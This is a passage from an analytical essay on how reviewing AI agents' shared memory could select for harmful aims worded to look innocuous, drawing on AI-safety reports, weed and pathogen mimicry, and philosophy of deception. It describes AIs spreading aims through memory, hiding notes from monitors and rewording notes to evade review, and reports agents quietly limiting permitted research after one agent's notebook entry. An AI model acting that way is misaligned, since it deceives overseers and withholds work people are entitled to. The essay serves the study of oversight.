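Unequal survival is less certain, because it depends on how much the reviewer reads. Suppose the reviewer reads only one entry in twenty per round, chosen at random, and treats those entries as before. The three survival rates become 0.955, 0.975 and 0.995, and average conspicuousness falls from 0.50 to about 0.493. Matching the effect of one full review would then take about 45 rounds of exact copying. An automated process that runs every night would do that in six or seven weeks, but a shop owner who opens the memory page every few months would in practice never reach that point.

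Reviewers also have to be consistent. If fifty owners each object to different phrases, only wordings that nearly all of them accept will spread. A single model that reviews every store by the same standard applies much steadier selection pressure. A reviewer that hardly distinguishes good entries from bad may still produce disguise if it reacts strongly to alarming words, because the equation concerns only how entries look.

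How closely a copy resembles the original entry depends on which part of the system makes it. When fifty agents load one file, each gets the text word for word. When a model merges several entries into one, it may keep the wording, blend it or replace it. OpenClaw's rule against saving recalled text again prevents only the most direct form of copying, as the shop's second note showed.

### Aims that give an agent a reason to copy them

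An entry can also become more common by affecting how often it is copied. Alex Mallen described how this might happen in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025). Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely when developers can't be sure of the systems' motives.

Mallen imagines an AI that dislikes something about how its developer handles AI welfare. It usually does nothing lasting about this, but occasionally it leaves a prominent note in a memory that humans can't read, to make later sessions more inclined to act. Some of those sessions may leave notes of their own, and over time the concern could grow strong enough that the AI tries to take power from the developer.

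The general argument is that an AI with a long-term aim has a reason to pass it on, since later sessions that share the aim can work toward it, while an AI that cares only about the current task has no such reason. A long-term aim that is rare when the AI is deployed might therefore become common by spreading through memory, and tests before release could miss it. Mallen adds that testers can't easily reproduce the "cumulative selection pressures" on the memories that remain after a long deployment.

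In the example of the 1,000 entries, this argument is about c. If a reviewer deletes 90% of conspicuous entries, each one has to leave more than ten copies per round for their number to grow. Ordinary note-taking won't produce that many, but an agent trying to spread an aim could write them in a few minutes.

Mallen's account does not depend on deletion. The version that worries him most requires an AI that intentionally hides notes from its overseers, which means it is already scheming. He thinks accidental spread is easier to handle, because a developer would notice the AI using its memory in undesirable ways and stop it. But that assumes the undesirable entries are noticeable, and the shops' aim of keeping the import running would be among the last things a developer noticed. That aim gives an agent no motive to recruit later sessions, and it spreads only because the software tells agents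 to save lessons.

In the first essay, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example. The follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), offers one. For a time, xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, which Mallen interprets as an odd trait spreading while the system was in use. The case supports the idea that traits can spread outside training, but not that they spread in disguise, because this trait was highly conspicuous.

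### Whether monitors would notice

The main reply comes from Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview. Section 5.5.3 considers a Claude Code session that comes across something that makes it misaligned and then tries to spread its new objectives to other sessions. It could do so by editing shared code, sending internal messages or asking users to post something for it. Automated monitors or employees see the text in all of these channels. Anthropic concludes that if a large piece of text carrying such objectives reached hundreds of sessions over a few days, a person would probably come across it.

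Anthropic also expects early attempts to fail and be noticed. The information might come to light without spreading far enough to do damage, or the misalignment it causes might be easy to spot. The company acknowledged that models could find channels nobody monitors or write text nobody can interpret. It rated that risk as low because Mythos Preview did not seem to reason in code during training, and because recent models often struggle to invent ciphers that a monitor can't break. It accepted that agents talking on the open internet would be monitored less, but few customers had access to this model.

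Mallen largely agrees with this assessment for now, but he objects that it depends on Mythos Preview being too poor at long-term planning and stealth, which he expects to change soon. He also doubts that early failures will give enough warning. An AI may not try to spread its aims until it has a good opportunity, so most attempts could come when they are likely to succeed.

How stealthy a model can be matters less to the argument about review than either side's discussion suggests. A reviewer who deletes the blunt notes and keeps the mild ones does the sorting that a scheming AI would otherwise have to do itself, so it can happen even if the agents that write the notes are hopeless at keeping secrets.

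Anthropic's reasoning also depends on the spreading text being unusual enough for somebody to recognize it as a problem. People would recognize and stop a plan for sabotage or a manifesto about AI welfare. But hundreds of sessions could read "The import runs best without interruptions", and every employee who saw it would take it for a remark about scheduling. The reply's point about behavior still applies. Agents that skip price checks leave a record of doing so, however innocent their notes are, and a monitor can read that record without interpreting the notes.

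### A refusal that spread through a notebook

A few months later, Anthropic reported a real case of an aim spreading through shared memory. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering events up to July 15, lists the case among safety process failures. The essay *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) recounts the incident in detail.

Several Claude agents shared a notebook and worked on a research task with little human contact. They had to find training data that looked harmless to monitors but would make a model misaligned. The agents submitted their datasets to an automated scorer, and the researchers followed progress mainly through the scores and summaries.

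One agent reasoned that it was in effect optimizing data to get past safety monitoring. It recognized that this was legitimate research in a controlled setting but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones. It recorded that decision in the notebook, and later agents read the entry and did the same. The scores still looked normal. After three days, someone noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found that the partial refusal had spread to several agents.

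This is good evidence that an aim can pass from one agent to others through memory, because the entry changed what its readers did and nobody had told them to follow it. It is harder to say how much the entry contributed, since the later agents also ran on Claude and faced the same uncomfortable task. Some of them might have refused without reading it.

The incident provides no evidence of selection for disguise. The agent had written its refusal openly, and the entry lasted three days because nobody was reviewing the notebook. A blunt entry had the same chance of surviving as a tactful one, so the covariance between conspicuousness and survival in Price's equation would be zero. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He finds the three-day delay worrying but suspects a failure of process, perhaps combined with one of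 trust, more than a misaligned model. He thinks an agent that is going to refuse should be free to say so.

The incident weakens the assurance about text channels but doesn't contradict it. It involved several agents, not hundreds, and a person found the entry within days. But that person looked in the notebook because the work was slow. If the agents had refined the old techniques a little faster, the entry could have stayed there much longer, even though it was in plain language that any employee could have read.

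Selection could have started if the researchers had deleted every entry that mentioned refusing and let the agents continue. A note such as "Refining existing methods gives the most reliable scores" would have survived and led to much the same work. Nobody has reported that this happened. According to the essay, Anthropic's own concern was that such problems would be much harder to trace if agents stopped writing their reasons in shared text.

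### Copying or reconstruction

Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, has long objected to treating ideas as things that copy themselves. In *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000), Sperber argues that one thing is a copy of another only if the original both caused it and supplied the features that make the two alike. Laughter spreads through a room without being copied in this sense, because the people who join in already knew how to laugh and didn't learn it from the person who started.

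One of his illustrations is a drawing that people pass along a line, each reproducing the previous person's version from memory. A meaningless scribble changes a little each time, and the changes add up. But people recognize a five-pointed star and draw the one they know, so a badly drawn star is likely to be followed by a good one. This is the main reason the first and last stars look alike.

A model that merges memory entries may work in the same way. From "Skip approval for price changes" and "The import runs best without interruptions", it infers that approvals have caused delays, and it describes those delays in its usual wording. It might have written the same sentence from the blunt entry alone or the mild one alone. The reviewer's deletions would then have no effect on the next generation's wording, and Lewontin's third condition would fail.

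The objection doesn't apply to files that agents load word for word, and it is weaker than it looks for merges. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd replied to Sperber in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture* (2002) by modeling ideas that people reconstruct imperfectly and pull strongly toward a few favored versions. Small differences vanish, as Sperber says, but if there are several favored versions, people mostly restore an idea to the nearest one, and even weak selection can then decide which version prevails. Summaries of the shops' notes might settle on either "Ask the owner about unusual prices" or "Imports run best without interruptions". A reviewer who prefers one could shape what the store contains even though no exact wording survives a merge.

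In experiments with language models, texts passed from model to model drift toward favored versions but retain traces of the source. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Jérémy Perez and colleagues (2024) had each model in a chain produce a new text from the one it received and pass it to the next. They tracked the texts' toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length. Small biases that were barely visible in a single step accumulated over the chain and drew texts toward typical values. The pull was stronger when the instructions were open-ended than when they were narrow, and stronger for toxicity than for length. A model told to "add insights" to a memory store should therefore erase more of the original wording than one told to remove duplicates.

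Models also keep some kinds of content more than others. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield (2023) had ChatGPT retell stories in chains like those psychologists use with people. ChatGPT tended to preserve negative, social and threatening content over other material. The owner's complaint in the shop's first note is content of that kind, unlike the date, so a few retellings would probably keep the complaint and lose the fact that it happened once.

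Distortion also depends on how tightly the developer controls the rewriting. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) passed texts through repeated machine translation and found that errors accumulated, but that more restrictive prompts reduced them. A developer who uses such prompts to keep memories accurate would also preserve whatever helped an entry pass review, which makes the store more open to selection.

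No reviewer deleted texts between steps in these three studies, so the studies measure only the second term of Price's equation. That term alone could produce disguise. If models tend to summarize in a mild, businesslike tone, the favored value of conspicuousness might be 0.10 instead of 0.50. If every entry moved halfway toward 0.10 each round, the average would fall from 0.50 to 0.30, then 0.20, then 0.15, without any deletion. A developer who found such a store might blame the reviewer for a change the summarizer made. To tell the two causes apart, an experimenter would have to run the same chains with and without deletion and compare the wording that remained.

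## How weeding, harvesting and testing have produced disguise in nature

Comparisons of what happens with and without deletion are easier to find among living things than in memory stores. Farmers have pulled weeds for thousands of years, collectors dig up wild herbs for the market, and clinics treat the infections that their tests detect. In some cases the survivors became harder to recognize, although plants and microbes cannot intend to hide.

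### Mimicry and camouflage

Biologists describe mimicry using three roles: the mimic, the biological model it resembles, and the operator that must tell them apart. When a harmless hoverfly has a wasp's stripes, the wasp is the biological model and a hungry bird is the operator. McElroy (2014), in *Vavilovian Mimicry*, applies these roles to farming, where the crop is the biological model, the weed is the mimic, and the operator may be a person, an animal or a machine. The name honors Nikolai Vavilov, an early twentieth-century Russian plant scientist who proposed that some weeds had adapted to farmers' efforts to remove them.

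In camouflage, the operator can't pick the organism out from its background, as with an insect on bark. McElroy counts this as a form of mimicry, but the operator's mistake is different. A farmer sees a mimic but takes it for rice, whereas someone walking past a camouflaged plant sees only stones.

### Weeds that resemble crops

False flax grows as a weed in flax fields. Pulling it from the standing crop is impractical, so growers separate the seeds after harvest with a winnowing machine, which throws different kinds of seed different distances. Weed seeds that land with the flax go back into the field the next year. Over many harvests, this favored weeds whose seeds fly as far as flax seeds, regardless of how they look to a person, until the machine could hardly separate the two.

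Common vetch, a weed of lentil fields, normally has rounded seeds, but one form has flat seeds that growers can't easily sort from lentils. Followers of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics, claimed that these plants were lentils that had turned into vetch. McElroy recounts how Rowlands refuted this in 1959. The flat-seeded plants could not breed with lentils. When crossed with ordinary vetch, they produced rounded and flat seeds in a ratio of three to one in the second generation, as expected if a single gene controls the shape. A change in one gene was enough to get the seeds past the sorters, though the plant was still vetch.

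Barnyard grass provides better evidence about hand weeding, because researchers can compare plants of the same species that do and don't resemble rice. Most barnyard grass sprawls and has red stems. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*, the form that mimics rice grows upright and has green stems, so a farmer is less likely to spot it. In 2019 a team from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Washington University reported how the two forms are related.

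*Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account by one of the researchers, describes how they first identified which plants were mimics. They grew more than 800 samples from across China in an experimental paddy, with three plantings of each, and repeated the work a year later with about 250. They then compared the genomes of mimetic and non-mimetic plants from the Yangtze River basin. The mimics had a narrower tiller angle, meaning that the side shoots at the base of the plant stay closer to upright, as in rice seedlings.

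The genomes indicate that the mimics arose from ordinary barnyard grass as recently as 1,000 years ago. The mimics went through a genetic bottleneck, so they descend from comparatively few plants. The parts of the genome that show signs of selection contain 87 genes that probably affect plant shape, including *LAZY1*, a key gene for tiller angle. Around that time, under the Song dynasty, China's economic center was moving to the Yangtze, the population was growing fast, and a quick-ripening rice from Southeast Asia allowed two harvests a year. Farmers may well have weeded more thoroughly as a result.

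The genetic evidence shows selection for upright plants, but it doesn't show that hand weeding caused it. Upright shoots might also help a weed reach the light in a crowded paddy. A comparison with the United States makes that explanation less likely. Ordinary barnyard grass is a major weed there, yet the form that mimics rice has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice-growing region. If upright growth helped mainly by catching light, it should have spread there too. Kenneth Olsen, a biologist on the team, suggests that the mimic hasn't spread because American growers use machines instead of weeding by hand. His explanation is speculative, and the two regions differ in many other ways.

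### A herb that matches the rocks

In the mountains of southwestern China, people dig up the bulbs of *Fritillaria delavayi*, a small herb used in traditional medicine. A kilogram of dried bulbs takes more than 3,500 plants and has sold for about 3,200 yuan, or $480. In some places the plant's leaves are green and stand out against the loose stones where it grows, while in others they are gray or brown and hard to see. *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant* (Niu, Stevens and Sun, 2021) investigates whether collectors caused the difference.

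They measured the colors of 155 leaves and 240 rocks from eight populations and calculated how different each leaf would look to a human eye from the local rocks. To estimate how heavily people had harvested a population, they compared the amount the village herb dealer had bought from 2014 to 2019 with the number of plants growing there. Leaves matched the rocks better where people had harvested more, with a correlation of −0.84 between harvesting and color difference.

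The sales records covered only six years, while harvesting had gone on for centuries, so the researchers also timed how long it took them to dig out a bulb. Digging time depends on the depth of the bulb and the structure of the rocks, which don't change from year to year. Plants were better camouflaged where digging was quick, with a correlation of 0.68 between digging time and the color difference between plants and their background. One population was fairly easy to dig but still green, and according to the records, people had collected little there.

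An online game tested whether the camouflage works on people. Each of 542 players searched for the plant in 14 photographs, with up to 15 seconds per photograph. Players took longer to find plants that stood out less. They could choose to see the photographs in full color or with red and green merged, roughly as a yak would see them. Those who chose full color were faster, which suggests that human collectors would put more pressure on leaf color than grazing animals would.

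The main rival explanation remains that the plant evolved camouflage to avoid being eaten by animals, as often happens in nature. The researchers saw no animal eating the plant in any of the eight populations, and its alkaloids, the compounds that make it valuable as medicine, are known to deter rodents. They acknowledge that more work is needed to rule animals out.

The correlations are also less solid than they look. They are calculated as if about 140 plants were separate pieces of evidence, but all the plants in a population share one harvesting figure and one average digging time, so each comparison rests on seven populations. It helps that both measures point in the same direction and that the collectors had no interest in leaf color. They wanted the bulbs and took more of the plants they could see.

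### An infection that two tests missed

In 2006 Swedish researchers discovered a variant of chlamydia, a common sexually transmitted bacterium, that had lost 377 letters of its DNA. Two widely used tests, made by Abbott and Roche, relied on detecting that stretch, so they missed the variant. A third, made by Becton Dickinson, detected a different stretch and still found it. Because each county chose its own tests, Sweden had unintentionally set up an experiment comparing counties whose tests missed the variant with counties whose tests found it.

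*Emergence and Spread of Chlamydia trachomatis Variant, Sweden* (Herrmann, Törner and colleagues, 2008) compared the counties. The table combines its results with later figures from four counties, two that had used one kind of test and two that had used the other.

| | Counties whose tests missed the variant | Counties whose tests detected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests that were positive, first half of 2004** | 7.8% | 7.9% |
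| **Tests that were positive, first half of 2006** | 6.7% | 7.8% |
| **Variant's share of infections, late 2006 to early 2007** | 20–64% | 7–19% |
| **Variant's share in four counties, 2007** | 56% | 19% |
| **Variant's share in four counties, 2015** | 6.5% | 5.2% |

Where the tests missed the variant, infected people went untreated and passed it on, so its share of infections grew. Meanwhile, the share of positive tests fell, which on its own would have looked like progress against the disease. *Repeat infection with Chlamydia trachomatis* reports that after laboratories changed their tests, reported cases in Sweden rose from 32,555 in 2006 to 47,099 in 2007. It describes the jump as a catch-up effect.

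The variant then lost most of its share but didn't disappear. It also declined in the counties that had been able to detect it all along, probably because fewer infections were arriving from the others. Some of the early differences between counties may have had another cause. Herrmann and colleagues point out that the variant was most common in Dalarna and could have been there longer. They also couldn't rule out a further advantage over ordinary strains, though the variant's later decline makes a large one unlikely.

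The variant's disguise did not improve over the years. Genetic typing gave identical profiles for 15 samples from 2015 and 102 from 2006 to 2009. The variant succeeded because a single deletion happened to keep two manufacturers' tests from detecting it, and it then passed on that deletion unchanged.

Evidence of the variant was available years before anybody acted on it. In *Emergence of the new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis*, Jurstrand, Olcén and colleagues (2010) examined records from Örebro County, where laboratories had used both a Roche test and an older method that grows the bacteria in cells. Each year from 2002, the share of positive results fell with the Roche test and rose with the older method. The researchers concluded that the variant was present before 2002.

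People noticed the missed chlamydia infections only because recorded cases fell unexpectedly. *Towards Multitarget Testing in Molecular Microbiology* recounts that Ripa and Nilsson saw a 25% fall in Halland County. They ran samples through a second test that detects a different gene, and 13% were positive on that test alone. In 2008 Abbott and Roche each released a test with two targets, so that a bacterium that has lost one of them still gives a positive result.

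Chlamydia could still escape detection by other tests. *The ‘Finnish new variant of Chlamydia trachomatis’ escaping detection* reports that in 2019 a variant with a single changed letter in another gene was widespread in Norway. It could cause a false negative on a test from a different manufacturer, Hologic. Of 97 samples on which two of Hologic's tests disagreed, 81 contained the variant. The researchers also found two further mutations that the same test missed.

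### Malaria parasites without the protein that tests detect

Most rapid tests for the deadliest form of malaria detect a protein called HRP2, which the parasite releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for it. If a patient carries only such parasites, the test may be negative, the clinic may give no malaria drugs, and mosquitoes can carry the infection to other people.

Watson, Slater and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the drivers of the spread of Plasmodium falciparum hrp2 gene deletions*, simulated this process. Selection for the deletion was strongest where malaria was rare and many people sought treatment. Where malaria is common, patients often carry several strains at once, so an ordinary strain can make the test positive, and treatment then removes the strains with the deletion too. In simulations that started with the deletion in 8% of strains, a fifth of infections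 consisted only of parasites with the deletion in less than five years if fewer than 25% of people had malaria and more than 30% of cases sought treatment. Clinics that ignored negative results or also used microscopes slowed the spread. The deletion soon vanished if it reduced a parasite's fitness to less than 90% of normal.

Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, looked for parasites with a deleted HRP2 gene in 12,572 people with symptoms at 108 health facilities near Ethiopia's borders. They gave everyone two rapid tests, one of which also detects a second protein from the same parasite. A positive result for the second protein but not for HRP2 suggested a deletion, and they checked a subset of these samples genetically. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7% of *P. falciparum* infections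 because of the deletion, ranging from 1.1% in Gambella to 14.9% in Tigray.

The parasites' DNA suggests that the deletion spread quickly. When a gene variant spreads slowly, reproduction gradually shuffles the DNA on either side of it. In the parasites without the HRP2 gene, this neighboring DNA was almost identical over a long stretch, while in ordinary parasites it varied. Feleke and colleagues conclude that this deletion had a single origin and expanded recently under strong selection. A similar gene makes HRP3, a protein that can also trigger the tests. Losses of that gene appeared to be older and to have arisen several times. The parasites therefore seem to have become hard to detect in two steps, and testing probably drove only the later one.

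Testing doesn't fully explain these deletions. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* shows that parasites with the deletions were in the country before the tests came into wide use. *Global risk of selection and spread of Plasmodium falciparum histidine-rich protein 2* (Watson, Tran and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Peru they emerged in places that had never relied on tests for HRP2, so the deletions may bring some unknown benefit. Later evidence has also weakened part of the 2017 simulation. The researchers had calibrated it with a survey that found the deletion in 6.4% of samples from the Democratic Republic of Congo, mostly from people without symptoms. A later study there, with better laboratory methods, found no deletions in patients who were ill. The Ethiopian evidence doesn't depend on that calibration.

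For the 2025 simulation, the researchers used repeated surveys from Eritrea and Ethiopia to estimate how much the deletion reduces a parasite's fitness. They put the relative fitness of a parasite with the deletion at 96.4%, meaning that it contributes about 3.6% less to new infections each day than an ordinary parasite. The benefit of going undetected could easily outweigh such a small disadvantage.

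The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends that countries switch tests once deletions cause more than 5% of cases to go undetected. Tigray and neighboring Amhara (11.5%) were both well above that. Watson and colleagues report that surveys had found deletions in 40 of 47 countries, but only three had switched tests. The available tests for other proteins are less sensitive, and the WHO had not approved any combined test that could replace the usual one in countries with two kinds of malaria. Health officials keep using a test they know misses some parasites because switching would cause misses of another kind.

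### Why disguise stays imperfect

Selection can stop improving a disguise while it is still imperfect. Many hoverflies, for example, only roughly resemble wasps. In *A comparative analysis of the evolution of imperfect mimicry* (2012), Heather Penney and colleagues compared species and found that larger hoverflies tend to be better mimics. They propose that a small fly makes a poor meal, so a bird gains little by checking whether it is a wasp. Because birds leave these rough mimics alone, selection no longer favors a closer match.

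A farmer has a similar reason to tolerate doubtful seedlings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 seedlings are weeds and the rest are rice, and that missing a weed is as bad as pulling a rice plant. By the rule given earlier for deleting memory entries, the farmer should pull any seedling with more than a 50% chance of being a weed. If 20% of the weeds and 5% of the rice plants lean slightly, 20 weeds and 45 rice plants will lean, so a leaning seedling has a 31% chance of being a weed. The farmer should leave it alone, even though weeds lean four times as often as rice. Because leaning weeds are then spared, standing straighter no longer helps a weed survive.

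The farmer can tolerate leaning seedlings only while weeds are uncommon. If 300 of the 1,000 seedlings are weeds, the farmer will see 60 leaning weeds and 35 leaning rice plants. The chance that a leaning seedling is a weed rises to 63%, so pulling leaning seedlings makes sense again. A rough disguise can stop working when too many weeds share it.

Disguise may also have disadvantages. McElroy notes that the barnyard grass adapted to rice paddies does poorly elsewhere because of seasonal drought. In some populations of the Chinese herb, the flowers as well as the leaves match the rocks, so insects might also overlook them. *Pollinator shift ensures reproductive success in a camouflaged alpine plant* tested whether this reduced pollination, and reports that the plants still reproduced successfully by relying on different pollinators. It is still an open question whether the shape of the barnyard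 grass that mimics rice harms it, and whether the grass will lose the resemblance now that farmers use herbicides.

### The samurai crab

Some appealing stories of selection by human eyes are wrong, such as the one about Japan's Heike crab, whose shell has ridges that look like the face of an angry samurai. In 1952 the biologist Julian Huxley suggested that fishermen had caused the resemblance by throwing back any crab with a face, out of respect for warriors who had drowned in a battle in 1185, and eating the rest. Carl Sagan later made the story famous on television.

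Joel Martin, a specialist in crustaceans, rejected the idea that fishermen had selected for samurai faces on crab shells by throwing back the crabs that had them. In *The Samurai Crab* (1993), he explained that the ridges that form the faces mark where muscles attach to the shell, and that related crabs elsewhere have similar patterns. The crabs are also too small to be worth eating, so fishermen throw all of them back. If crabs with and without faces survive equally well, fishing does not select for faces.

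The examples from paddies, mountains and clinics include comparisons between populations under different operators, which the crab story lacked. Without such a comparison, mild wording throughout a memory store does not show that human review selected for it, because a summarizer could have produced that wording alone.

### Weeds that became crops

Rye began as a weed in fields of wheat and barley. McElroy reports that its Turkish name means "the plant that torments the wheat and barley". Afghan farmers swept its seed heads from their fields with brooms, or waited until it grew taller than the wheat and mowed it off. Those who mowed it were exempt from taxes.

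Farmers who pulled out the weeds they recognized left the rye that looked most like their wheat. Harvesting then favored rye that kept its seeds on the stalk, because seeds that fell to the ground were not gathered. The rye also came to have larger seeds. When farming spread to places with colder winters and poorer soil, rye outgrew the wheat, and people began to grow it deliberately. Oats have a similar history. Vavilov called such plants secondary crops.

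Selection for looking useful can produce something useful. This happened with rye because the traits people selected for, such as large seeds that stay on the stalk, are much of what makes a cereal good. False flax seeds only had to fly as far as flax seeds in the winnowing machine, so selection made the plant a better imitation of flax without making it a source of linen.

Even then, McElroy stresses, very few weeds have become crops. Barnyard grass shows that a weed's resemblance to a crop is only loosely connected to its usefulness. According to *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, people in East Asia and India domesticated two cereals from this group of grasses. A paddy weed has the largest grains of any variety in its species, but the East Asian cereal came from a different variety.

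### How far the parallel with memory review goes

In memory review, useful entries are the model in the biological sense, harmful entries that resemble them are the mimics, and the reviewer is the operator. The shop agent's note "Owner prefers to hear about the import only if it fails outright" would be a mimic, because a reviewer reads it and mistakes it for an ordinary preference. A remark about skipping checks that sits among many routine notes in a long file would be closer to camouflage, because the reviewer overlooks it.

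| | Rice paddy | Malaria clinic | Memory store |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people want to remove** | Weeds | Infections | Harmful aims |
| **Operator** | Farmer | Rapid test | Reviewer |
| **What the operator goes by** | Shape and color | HRP2 | Wording |
| **What gets through** | Upright, green weeds | Parasites without HRP2 | Innocuous-looking aims |
| **How survivors multiply** | Seeds | New infections | Merges, summaries and new notes |

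Memory review closely parallels these cases in that what stands out depends on who is looking. One manufacturer's test readily detected the Swedish variant while two others missed it, much as the note about orphaned children would alarm a shop owner but not a programmer. A drop in the number of flagged entries is also as ambiguous as the Swedish test results were, because it can mean that fewer entries are harmful or that the reviewer is missing more of them.

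The comparison also holds in that the sign can disappear while the harm remains. The malaria parasite lost a protein that it could almost do without, and it still causes malaria. Similarly, a note can lose the word "skip" and still lead an agent to let bad prices through. But losing the protein was only a slight disadvantage to the parasite, whereas it is unknown how much influence an aim loses when an agent words it mildly.

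The example of rye suggests that a reviewer's criteria matter as much as their strictness. Keeping notes because they sound calm will fill the store with calm-sounding notes, but if the reviewer keeps notes whose advice has worked when tried, some of them may really be good advice.

The parallel is weaker on generation time and population size. Barnyard grass took roughly 1,000 yearly generations to produce its mimics, and a store that merges its entries every night would go through that many in under three years, so memory could change much faster than weeds did. But a paddy contains vast numbers of weeds, while one agent's memory may contain a few dozen entries, and in small populations chance often outweighs selection. In Watson and colleagues' malaria simulations, the deletion's fate was hardest to predict in places with very few infections, where it could die out by chance even though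 conditions favored it. Disguise would therefore be more likely to develop in the fifty shops' shared store than in any single shop's folder.

The most serious difference between the biological cases and agent memory is in how copying works. The chlamydia variant looked the same on genetic typing after nine years, and vetch could acquire flat seeds and remain just as much a weed, because other genes control the rest of the plant. But the wording of a memory entry determines both its appearance and its aim, so a merge that rewords the entry can remove both the disguise and the aim. Files that agents load word for word are much closer to the biological cases.

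Finally, an agent, unlike a weed, may be able to predict what will be removed. It may have read the review instructions or noticed which of its notes have disappeared, and it can word its next notes accordingly. It might do so to hide an aim, which would be scheming, or only because it has learned that people prefer polite notes. Either way, it could arrive in one step at wording that selection would need many rounds to produce. If notes milder than any the agents had written before appear after only one or two reviews, selection has had little time to act, so a developer should first find out what the agents knew about the reviewer.

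## Whether concealment without intent is deception

Four shop owners could each find the line "The import runs best without interruptions" in their agent's memory, and it could have got there in a different way each time. Each owner takes it for a harmless remark about scheduling and keeps it, and the agent goes on skipping price checks.

- The lucky note: an agent wrote the line in good faith after one bad night, and it survived its only review by chance.
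- The spreading wording: agents worded the lesson in many ways, and over a year this version left the most copies because reviewers kept it.
- The summarizer's wording: the model that merges notes describes everything in a mild, businesslike tone. It would have written the same line if nobody had ever deleted anything.
- The reworded note: an agent saw the owner delete other notes about skipping approval, expected to lose its own, and changed the words so that the owner would miss the point.

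The reworded note gives a developer reason to distrust the agent and everything else it writes. In the other three cases, the developer needs only a better reviewer or a different summarizer. Philosophers disagree about which of the four cases count as deception because they differ on what separates deceiving someone from misleading them by accident.

### An intended false belief

On the traditional account, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief, so honest error does not count. Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, discusses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, who told his son that the son's keys were on Mele's desk, wrongly believing that they were. Mele calls this unintentional deception. Krstić replies that Mele was trying to inform his son and made a mistake. The agent that wrote the lucky note made the same kind of mistake.

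Of the four notes, only the reworded one is deceptive on this account. For a language model, "intention" can simply mean that the agent chose its words because it predicted they would lead the reviewer to a false conclusion. Rewording a note after a deletion doesn't prove that intention. Suppose an agent saw the owner delete "Kill the orphaned children before the import" and wrote "Stop leftover processes before the import" instead. The agent changed its wording in response to the deletion, but the owner now understands the note better.

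The traditional account leaves out most animals. Female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that fly down to mate. This looks like deception, though the female presumably doesn't intend to make the males believe anything.

### A misleading signal that pays

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, offered an account in *Signals* (2010) that doesn't mention minds. It measures the information that a message m carries about a state of the world q as

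I(m, q) = log₂ (P(q | m) / P(q))

The result is positive if the message makes the state more probable and negative if it makes it less probable. A message carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises that of a false one. Skyrms calls it deception if the sender systematically sends such messages and benefits at the receiver's expense.

Suppose a reviewer expects 10% of notes to be harmful and knows that 50% of harmful notes and 95% of harmless ones sound mild. Reading a mild note lowers the reviewer's estimate of the probability of harm from 10% to about 5.5%, so the tone carries about −0.86 bits of information about harm. If the note is harmful, its tone has made the reviewer's estimate less accurate.

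Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms's definition covers too much. If a ball is under one of three cups and you turn over an empty one, the probability rises for both remaining cups, including the wrong one. Skyrms would have to say that the empty cup misled you. Fallis and Lewis say that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

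They also require that the sender's benefit explain why the sender uses the signal. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4 points, compared with 0 if the receiver knew the truth, but an uninformative signal would earn 12. The sender benefits by Skyrms's measure, yet that benefit can't explain choosing a signal that earns 8 points less than the alternative, so the misleading signal may be a mistake. They drop the requirement that the receiver lose something, because people tell white lies for the hearer's good.

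Fallis and Lewis's account has the strange consequence, which they accept, that the flash no longer deceives male fireflies once the males have evolved to allow for predators. The flash then means that either a mate or a predator is nearby, which is true. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* asks whether the same reasoning would excuse an executive who says that everyone knows the company lies.

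Memory review could produce the same puzzle. Suppose selection continues until 95% of harmful notes sound mild, the same share as harmless notes. A reviewer who knows this will still put the probability of harm at 10% after reading a mild note. The tone no longer misleads that reviewer, so on this view it is no longer deceptive, even though it now disguises harmful notes perfectly and more of them get through than before.

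In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis (2021) later proposed a different account of what a signal means, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. In practice the puzzle would rarely arise for memory, because a shop owner doesn't know what share of harmful notes sound mild. An owner who still expects them to sound harmful can stay wrong for years.

### Misleading as a function

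Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, call something deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it succeeds. A thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Either selection or a person's intention can give something a function, so the definition covers both deceptive fireflies and human liars. It doesn't require the deceiver to benefit or anyone to be harmed.

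In this account, whether a misleading signal is deception or error also depends on its history. Artiga and Paternotte imagine a sudden mutation that makes part of a population misuse a signal. They call this a collective error, because the mutation didn't spread through its misleading effect. If a software update made every summary milder overnight, the new tone would be a collective error too, even if it got hundreds of harmful notes past their reviewers.

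The wording that spread meets the definition only if it passed reviews by misleading people. If it spread because the summarizer favors short sentences, misleading people isn't its function. The later paper *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) adds that a deceptive thing must cause or maintain a false representation by partly copying something else, so keeping the truth from somebody isn't enough. An owner who reads the line about interruptions and concludes that it concerns scheduling has a false belief, but one who scrolls past it may have no belief about it.

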